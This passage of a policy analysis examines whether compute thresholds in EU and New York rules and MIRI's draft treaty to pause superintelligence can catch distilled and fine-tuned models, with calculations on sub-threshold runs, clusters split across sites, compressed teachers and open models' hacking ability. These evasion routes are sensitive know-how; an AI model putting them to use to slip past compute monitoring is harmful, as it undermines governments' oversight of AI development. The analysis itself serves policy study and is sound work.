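The distilled model exceeds only the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and Alibaba's pretraining alone had already put Qwen2.5-32B above it. Alibaba has duties for the original model, but DeepSeek has none for the reasoning ability it added. That would be true even if DeepSeek could not estimate Alibaba's computation, because the guidelines would then set the threshold for fine-tuning at a third of 10²³ FLOP, about 20 times what DeepSeek used.

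Counting the teacher's training wouldn't change the result under the 10²⁵ threshold, because the total would be only about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the teacher had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting that training would put every student above all these thresholds, even one fine-tuned for 26 minutes like s1. Using that teacher would make no difference under the actual rules, because the EU and the amended New York Act don't count the teacher's training, and the student would still have cost far too little to fall under New York's original clause.

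### Why counting the teacher is difficult

The fine-tuning run accounts for about 0.02% of the computation behind DeepSeek's student, so a rule that counts only fine-tuning misses nearly all of it. The base model's computation is fairly easy to count when its developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. A regulator has to identify the teacher before counting its computation. Watermarks can sometimes help with this, but only for someone who can test the student.

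Counting the teacher's full total toward each student would also create a fairness problem, because one teacher can have thousands of students. A university group that fine-tuned a small model on public traces could end up with the duties of a frontier lab. New York's $5 million floor avoided this, but it also excluded nearly all the copies that this kind of fine-tuning produces. A $1,000 floor would have covered DeepSeek's student and many academic projects, but not s1.

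### What a regulator could check

A regulator that knows who developed a model can start by checking the developer's chip use. The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from chip-hours, which cloud invoices or cluster logs could confirm. But a large company could easily hide a run of about 1,200 chip-hours, roughly what DeepSeek's student model took, among its other jobs.

The base model is often identifiable too. A fine-tuned student usually keeps its base model's design and vocabulary, and an inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. To identify the teacher, a regulator could ask for the training data and look for payments to a hosted service, then check them against that service's records. It would be much harder to disprove a developer's claim that it used traces from a public collection.

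Regulators can test a student model's capabilities without knowing which model taught it. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A student that trails its teacher might fall short of that standard and still be dangerous. California also wants definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can test a published model even when they can't calculate the computation behind it because the developer keeps that secret.

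A regulator can make any of these checks only if it knows that the developer or the model exists. The EU's duties start when a provider puts a model on the Union market, which can include internal use that affects people's rights or is essential to a service. A hidden programme would not release or report anything, so a regulator would first have to find its chips or its staff.

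## A draft treaty with numbers: the MIRI agreement

New York and the EU rely on developers to report themselves, so their rules don't help find a secret group's chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, starts with the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so governments should halt its development until they can make it safe.

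*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and update the limits. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹.

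| What the draft limits | What happens |
|---|---|
| A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, aimed at models older than the treaty | Banned |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| A training run below 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or, since April 2026, above 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

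The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much more efficient to train, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the limits useless. The restrictions cover new chip designs, ways of training across scattered sites, and teaching or publishing prohibited work.

### Why these numbers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. It is also unknown how much computation a dangerous model would need. In a post published alongside the draft, MIRI calls the thresholds a gamble and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

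MIRI put the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because that is slightly below what some strong models of 2025 used. It gives 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and considered neither model dangerous in the relevant sense. The margin allows for better methods arriving in the one to two years that MIRI imagined would pass before the treaty took effect. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models.

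The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications to them.

The MIRI agreement sets its monitoring threshold at a level that hobbyists were unlikely to cross by accident and at which models had so far seemed harmless. It estimates that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. This is partly why the limit for unregistered clusters is 16 chips. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find.

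Models trained with 10²² FLOP may not stay harmless, because the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. The draft uses an older estimate that it falls by a factor of three annually. A month after the draft's release, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a factor of 16 to 60. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it found the least computation used to reach each score on an index of general ability, then fitted a line to the decline in that minimum over time. The author's best guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

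A critic in the comments pointed out that the results for individual scores ranged from a factor of about 2 to almost 30,000. The critic also thought that newer models were more likely to have been tuned to the tests, but agreed that a factor of three was too low. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 20 a year, matching R1's level of ability two years after R1 would take 10²² FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²³ at a factor of three.

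Distillation probably explains part of this fall, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists it as one reason catching up can be fast. The estimate counts the computation used to train each model, but not the computation that went into any teacher model. A treaty that stopped frontier training would also stop the supply of better teachers, though existing ones would remain.

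### How long 16 chips really take

The week comes from assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at 50% of their peak. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so this gives the same speed as running at the full 16-bit peak:

10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Scher and colleagues describe these settings as realistic but optimistic. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same cluster needs just over 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold, six months to reach the post-training limit, and five years to reach the ban.

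The slower speed makes the 16-chip limit a better barrier to pretraining than the draft suggests. It matters much less for distillation, because a typical run uses far less than 10²² FLOP.

### The distillation cases against the limits

The table shows how the draft's rules would apply to the main cases if each run took place after the treaty came into force. The times are calculated for 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak, except the time to generate DeepSeek's samples, which is based on measured speeds.

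| Case | Size | Under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 examples | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | No oversight | 12 minutes |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32B student | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | No oversight | 3 days |
| Fine-tuning a 7B student on 1.2 million examples | 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | No oversight | 5 to 7 days |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 70B student | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | No oversight | 6.6 days |
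| Generating DeepSeek's 800,000 samples | 3 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | Inference, so not a training run | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, no teacher | about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP | No oversight, but only just | 15 days or more |
| Pretraining SmolLM3 (3B) | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | a year |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-7B | 8 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | 4 years |
| Pretraining Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | over 5 years |
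| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | over 17 years |
| Holding R1 in memory at 8 bits | 671 GB | No registration | – |
| Holding Kimi K3 in memory as published | 1,561 GB | Registration, since April 2026 | – |

All the fine-tuning runs fall below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. The s1 run is below it by a factor of more than 2,000, and the run for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is below it by a factor of six. DeepSeek's training set is small enough that a student of about 190 billion parameters could train on it without exceeding the threshold, but a group with 16 H100s would run out of memory long before reaching that size.

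The limits do stop a hidden programme from building its own strong base model. Training even SmolLM3 would need approval, and training a 32-billion-parameter model as good as Olmo 3 or Qwen2.5 would be illegal. But the treaty would not undo past pretraining. A group that kept a copy of Qwen2.5-32B could go on fine-tuning it, and each run the size of those used for s1 or DeepSeek's student would be legal.

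Pruning falls in between. Mistral used roughly 1.3 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP to make its 14-billion-parameter model from a larger one. If this counts as post-training of the larger model, the draft would ban it, though at the low end of the range that would depend on whether inspectors counted the compute used to run the teacher.

### Whether the draft accepts copying

Scher and colleagues never use the word "distillation". "Data generation" appears once, in the definitions, and the article on training doesn't count the computation used to generate data toward a run's total. They discuss inference at more length, and their draft mostly protects it so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI systems.

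Registered data centres could therefore go on running existing models, while inspectors checked that the chips weren't being used for prohibited training. One way to prevent such training is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large training runs. MIRI listed a project on such limits in July 2026. Slow cables would not stop a teacher model from writing reasoning traces, since that is ordinary inference. A data centre could legally produce millions of traces under inspection, and a hidden programme could buy them like any other customer, unless the provider's own checks stopped it.

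The MIRI authors knowingly accept some modification of old models. They say that small-scale training, meaning what 16 H100s can do in a realistic time, probably poses minimal risk. They also justify the post-training limit by assuming that large modifications take a lot of computation. But the s1 run used about 1/22,000 of that limit and doubled its student's score on AIME 2024, with some help from budget forcing.

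It is less clear whether they considered how much a small training run can copy. They cite R1 as a model slightly above the ban's threshold but don't mention the six smaller models distilled from it, which DeepSeek had released ten months earlier. Yet they warn that new methods that got far more out of fine-tuning or inference would seriously endanger the agreement, and distillation fits that description well. The most likely explanation is that they were concentrating on superintelligence, which they don't expect anyone to build by copying a model from 2025.

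The research restrictions wouldn't close the gap. Developing or publishing a far more efficient distillation method might count as restricted research. But following a recipe from 2025 is not research, and the software is already on thousands of computers. Inspectors can require approved techniques only for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

Scher and colleagues recognise that more capable models would call for different rules. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research for their inference to be a serious problem, but models have improved a great deal since then.

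### Many runs below the limit

The draft applies its limits to each training run and has no rule for adding runs together. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s could complete about 20 runs a year of just under 10²² FLOP each. If each run started from the previous run's model, the total compute would exceed the post-training limit after about six months, although no single run would need approval.

A group could try to pretrain SmolLM3 this way by saving the model every 18 days and calling whatever came next a new run. Inspectors who found this would surely recognize it as a single run, and the draft also bars parties from research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Still, a treaty shouldn't depend on how an inspector interprets the word "run". New York, California and the EU already add later training to the original compute total, and the draft could do the same. This would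 add little work, since developers would mainly have to record which earlier model each new one was trained from.

This change would hardly affect distillation if the total started at zero when the treaty took effect, because a group could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter student on five datasets as large as DeepSeek's before reaching 10²² FLOP. If the total included the base model's original pretraining, almost any fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B would be illegal, including harmless work by companies and universities.

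### Many sites below the limit

A group could also divide its chips among small sites. The original draft already counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over any network. It also barred owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that enforcing such rules is harder. Someone could hide thousands of chips in sites each below the limit, train one model across them over the internet, and deny everything if inspectors found one of the sites.

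MIRI reviewed the research on this kind of training and simulated how well it would work at larger scales. In April 2026, it added the memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. The original draft treated memory as less important than speed. Under the new rule, an unregistered site can hold nine H200s instead of sixteen, because each H200 has 141 GB. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

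The change also affects distillation, although MIRI doesn't discuss this. Sixteen H200s could hold Kimi K3 and stay within the original limit, but the memory rule would require that cluster to be registered. The largest open-weight teachers therefore no longer fit in an unregistered cluster in their published form. R1 still fits, and so does Kimi K2.6 on eight H200s. A version of K3 compressed to about 875 GB would also fit, and could serve as a teacher if it still produced good traces. The rule covers only the accelerators' own memory, so a group could keep part of a model in ordinary server memory, though the model would run much more slowly.

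Splitting a teacher between two sites is also easier than splitting a training run. In training, the sites must exchange corrections for all the parameters. To generate text, the site with the first half of the layers only has to send the other site the model's internal state for each token, which takes 14 KB for a width of 7,000 numbers at 2 bytes each. At 2,450 tokens a second, the rate estimated for R1 on 16 H100s, the link would carry about 0.3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary fast internet connection can handle. The arrangement would still be illegal, because the chips would be working together, but the traffic would not look unusual.

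If each site can hold a whole teacher, the sites don't need to communicate while generating samples. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could generate 800,000 samples in a little over two days instead of 23. The operators could then send the text to one site or carry it there on a memory stick. It is debatable whether chips that share only a finished file are "networked to perform workloads together", as the definition requires.

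A patient group needs only one site, so MIRI's argument about tens of thousands of sites and technicians who might talk doesn't apply to it. Two servers might involve only a handful of people. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to take until the second year to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips. For clusters that small, the authorities would rely mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records, informants and investigations of the black market.

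The paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips. MIRI concedes in its post on the thresholds that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

### Amendments that would reach distillation

The draft could count the computation used to generate a student's training data, as the EU does for private data. That would be fairly easy for developers who generate their own data and keep records. But it would not bring DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student up to the monitoring threshold. Generating the samples took at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the total including fine-tuning would be at most 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

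Counting the teacher's training compute would put this student over the limit, because R1 alone took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But many useful teachers are also above 10²⁴, so the rule would amount to a ban on training with text generated by strong models. Many web pages contain such text, so a developer could break the rule without knowing it. Universities would lose a standard way to make small models that are cheap to run.

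Inspectors could apply the rule to runs above 10²² FLOP, where they already see the training data. To apply it to s1, they would have to lower the reporting threshold by a factor of more than 2,000. By MIRI's comparison, an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so a home computer could match the s1 run's computation in one to three days. With the threshold that low, millions of people could cross it by accident, which MIRI wanted to avoid.

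Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might have to lower the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit were also halved, to 640 GB, R1 would no longer fit at 8 bits but would still fit at 4. A 32-billion-parameter student needs 512 GB for full fine-tuning, so a group could still train one, though it would take about six days instead of three. QwQ-32B, which works about as well as R1 as a teacher, needs only about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits. A limit low enough to exclude it would cover many gaming computers. Even at 8 chips, authorities would have to find and monitor many more small clusters, most of which belong to universities and ordinary companies.

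Limits on inference would target the teacher model. Registered data centres could hide reasoning traces, verify their customers' identities, or refuse to produce large sets of worked solutions. The draft only requires inspectors to establish what kind of work the chips are doing. To recognise a training set, someone would have to read users' prompts and the model's answers, which would seriously intrude on privacy. Even then, the limits wouldn't cover teacher models running in unregistered clusters.

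A numerical cap on inference would also go out of date quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), by a MIRI fellow, tests whether extra inference undermines the draft's limits. He found that the cost of running a fixed set of tests at a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 73 a year. Much of that saving should carry over to generating reasoning traces. He concludes that using each new model's output to train a better one remains a challenge for the thresholds, although he couldn't tell from his data whether any laboratory was doing this.

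He was less worried about people running a weak model for longer. He estimated that a model trained with a tenth of a stronger model's computation needs about 25 times as much inference to match it, though the token counts in his GPQA example give a factor of 14. More inference eventually stops helping. His analysis leaves out sampling many answers and keeping the best, which is how developers often build distillation sets. A limit on inference would therefore be more useful against the production of training data than against ordinary use, but the two uses are hard to tell apart.

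Controlling weights would limit access to both the teacher and the base model. Governments could forbid developers to publish new weights, require them to guard closed models against theft, and make websites remove weights that are already public. Removal would inconvenience researchers and companies much more than a hidden programme, which could keep its copies. The other two measures would stop the programme from getting stronger models than it already had. Governments would also have to restrict access to hosted services to stop it from copying closed models through their answers.

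The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that both open weights and the security of closed ones would matter less if the best results required enormous amounts of inference. A group with 16 chips could then have a strong model without being able to use it fully, though the group could still use it to generate training data slowly.

A ban on publishing weights would also have political drawbacks. Hospitals and companies that run open models privately would have to send their data to a hosted service or keep using old models. Countries without a leading AI company would depend on American and Chinese providers for newer models. Scher and colleagues hope that continued access to AI will persuade those countries to join the treaty, and this amendment would make that access less valuable.

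## Whether a compute cap can tolerate copies that trail the frontier

Under the MIRI draft, a group with two servers could keep fine-tuning old models, and inspectors would probably never find it. Governments might be able to tolerate that, as long as the group's copies stay far enough behind the frontier that they can't do much harm.

### The case for tolerating copies

A student model learns from its teacher, so a cap that stops new teachers also limits what new students can learn. All six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below it on single attempts. If nobody may train a model stronger than today's best, a hidden programme can at most approach that model by distilling it. Governments can test the same model to find out what they need to prepare for.

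Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a more general argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They model a system's performance as a function of the money spent on training it, with the same money buying more performance as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Through what they call the access effect, more people can reach a given level of performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money. The companies with the most compute should therefore discover dangerous capabilities first, and they can build defences before smaller groups catch up. For example, they could use their best model to find and fix software flaws before a weaker model can exploit them.

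The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer, but thinks that trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

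Toner also argues that a government that wants to limit the most advanced models can watch the largest clusters. Keeping everyone from a particular capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because that capability keeps getting cheaper. She considers export controls on chips useless against someone stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but a realistic way to limit how many groups can train frontier models. By the same reasoning, a compute cap could achieve MIRI's main goal of delaying superintelligence and still fail to stop people from misusing weaker models.

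A cap would also, over time, shrink the lag between the leaders and everyone else. According to Pilz and colleagues, leaders stay ahead only while they keep improving. When performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, they stall and everyone else catches up. A cap would impose a ceiling artificially, so defenders could no longer count on having a much stronger model than the attackers.

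Defenders would still have far more chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can run over 6,000 times as many copies of a model as a programme with 16. Pilz and colleagues think greater numbers could support a good defence near a ceiling, but perhaps not in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They also point out that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools first.

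### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, the group took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of comparisons in resampled data. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The lag averaged three months in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

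Epoch AI warns that these figures probably understate the real gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

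*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same difference. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It scored 91.4% on the public GPQA Diamond benchmark, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 41.7% against 78.0% on a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

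Researchers test hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's research overview, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

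| What was compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Overall ability of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | – | 8 to 10 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | June 2026 | just under 7 months |
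| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one consumer chip (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | a year or less |

The last row is the most worrying for a cap, since a programme with 16 H100s has far more capacity than one gaming chip. But none of these figures measures how fast a hidden programme could catch up by itself, because companies with large clusters trained the open models. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s 29 years. A cap would also stop those companies from training better open models.

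The two servers also can't run every open model. Kimi K3 is too big for them in its published form, but the older Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, fits. K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. The memory limit therefore adds to a small programme's lag, unless it can use a heavily compressed K3.

### Trailing models that are already dangerous

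A six-month delay offers no protection if the older model can already do serious harm. The evidence is clearest for hacking, because official testers can measure whether an attack works.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone has given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

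K3 was much weaker at building new attack tools. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. This gap may close soon. According to Epoch AI's overview, the newer open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

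Safety training on open models offers little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when asked to build an attack as a technical task. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were accurate, so this is weaker evidence of danger than the hacking results. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals with further training.

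Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that pushed the absolute limit of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

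| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% and kept K3.1 Pro below a model that was already public. But the released version, which came out three months after K3, still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from its general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. A group with its own hacking examples could presumably restore part of what Moonshot took out, though Moonshot's figures don't show how much training that would take.

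Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. I expect a hospital to be slow even with free defensive software, since someone has to install and test it.

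A cap therefore comes too late to create an adaptation buffer for capabilities in models that are already public, but it could still lengthen the buffer for capabilities that only closed models have.

### Falling compute requirements

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do five years from now what takes about 3,900 chips today. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If the computation needed kept falling, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

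A more extreme example is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the index with about a ninetieth as much training compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than K2.5 and used about 11 times as much compute. Neither comparison counts computation that Moonshot may have saved by training on other companies' outputs.

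Nuclear weapons are easier to control in this respect. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but that the limits were at least somewhat enforceable because every weapon depends on enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

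MIRI's draft therefore proposes restricting research as well as computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to improve frontier methods, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Restricting research would probably slow progress a great deal, since most progress comes from large teams that publish or sell what they make. It would be less effective against a few researchers working in secret, though they would have little compute for testing ideas.

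AI systems that can do AI research would weaken this reply. A hidden programme could then use a model in place of human researchers, so interviews with human experts would not reveal it.

### Students that pass their teachers

A student model that only imitates its teacher usually can't outperform it, but one that has another source of improvement can.

The clearest example is Skywork-OR1-32B, which the Chinese company Skywork made in 2025 by training DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. This raised the model's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from 57.8% to 72.8%. It beat R1 on both AIME exams and roughly matched it on LiveCodeBench, with a twentieth of R1's parameters.

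A student can also outperform its teacher by using more computation at inference, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student did on AIME with majority voting. The comparison is uneven because R1 could use majority voting too, but that might not matter to a programme that can't run R1 quickly. Tools can also help a student outperform its teacher, as they did for the small students that searched Wikipedia.

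Kimi K3 may be a much larger example of a student model beating its teacher on some tests. White House adviser Kratsios alleges that Moonshot distilled it from Claude Fable, The Decoder reports. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, did a great deal of its own training, and had little time to learn from Fable 5.

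Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The six versions of the method they compared performed about the same. All six left a large gap between the trained model's score on one attempt and the base model's score when given 256 attempts, so training could still have drawn out much more of the base model's ability. On this evidence, a student can overtake its teacher on average scores while remaining limited by its own base model. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and practice in interactive environments might overcome this limit, and reinforcement learning has already produced programs that play Go better than any human teacher.

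Reinforcement learning needs a cheap way to check answers. Mathematics, programming and hacking all have one, since an attack either works or doesn't. A biology student model would need laboratory results, which are slow and expensive. A hidden programme's student model is therefore more likely to surpass its teacher at hacking than at designing pathogens. The programme could also find enough compute to try, since a run like DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B would take a few weeks on 16 H100s.

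### A worked scenario

Suppose an effective compute cap starts on 1 January 2027. The best closed models stay at the level they have reached by then, called the frozen frontier here. A hidden programme has 16 H100s and downloads the best open-weight model, which trails the frontier by L months. It has no access to closed models or their output. When does the programme reach the frozen frontier?

If the programme waits for methods to improve and then trains for one year, the time in years is

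T = 1 + ln((1 − s) × F / R) / ln g,

where

- F is the computation needed to train the frozen frontier with the methods of January 2027
- R is what the programme can do in a year, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP
- g is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year
- s is the share of F that the downloaded model already provides

Pilz and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a factor of 4 a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, the frontier advances by a factor of 12 a year, so a model that lags by L months has s = 12^(−L/12). A model six months behind is then worth 29% of the frontier's computation.

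For F, the starting case uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With L = 6 and g = 3, the missing computation would take the two servers about 1,800 years using the methods of January 2027. After 6.8 years of improvement, it would take one year. The programme would therefore reach the frozen frontier in October 2034. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Years after the cap | Date |
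|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.8 | October 2034 |
| Lag of 4 months | 7.6 | August 2034 |
| Lag of 12 months | 8.0 | January 2035 |
| F of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-5 | 6.0 | December 2032 |
| F of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.9 | November 2036 |
| 160 H100s instead of 16 | 5.7 | September 2032 |
| Needs fall 20-fold a year | 3.5 | mid-2030 |
| Needs fall 1.5-fold a year | 19.5 | mid-2046 |
| No further progress in methods | about 1,800 | never, in practice |

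The rate of progress in methods, g, matters most. Raising it from 3 to 20 saves more than four years, while ten times as many chips save about two. Without further progress, the programme would never reach its target and would stay at about the level of the mid-2026 frontier, apart from whatever reinforcement learning added. Tripling the lag from 4 to 12 months delays the programme by only five months, because even a good open model leaves most of the computation to do. The lag matters mainly on the first day, when it determines what the programme can download.

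The factor of 20 is MIRI's best guess for a year without a compute cap. The figure under a cap should be lower because there would be no newer teacher models to copy, and perhaps much lower if governments also restricted research.

The formula is crude, and its dates are probably too early. It assumes that the programme can continue training from the downloaded model as easily as from any other. But two servers can't hold a trillion-parameter model for full training, so new methods would have to fit the same ability into a model with fewer than 80 billion parameters.

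Access to closed models would change the answer more than any number in the table. If companies kept selling access to the frozen models, the programme could collect their outputs and use them to copy some skills, such as contest mathematics, within weeks. If someone stole and shared the frozen weights, the programme would have all the frontier models' capabilities that day, provided it had enough memory to run them.

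### What builds up during a long pause

The scenario follows one small group, but a pause of eight years or more would also give companies and governments time to prepare. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this danger in a different proposal, Plan A from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build chips. The world's computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

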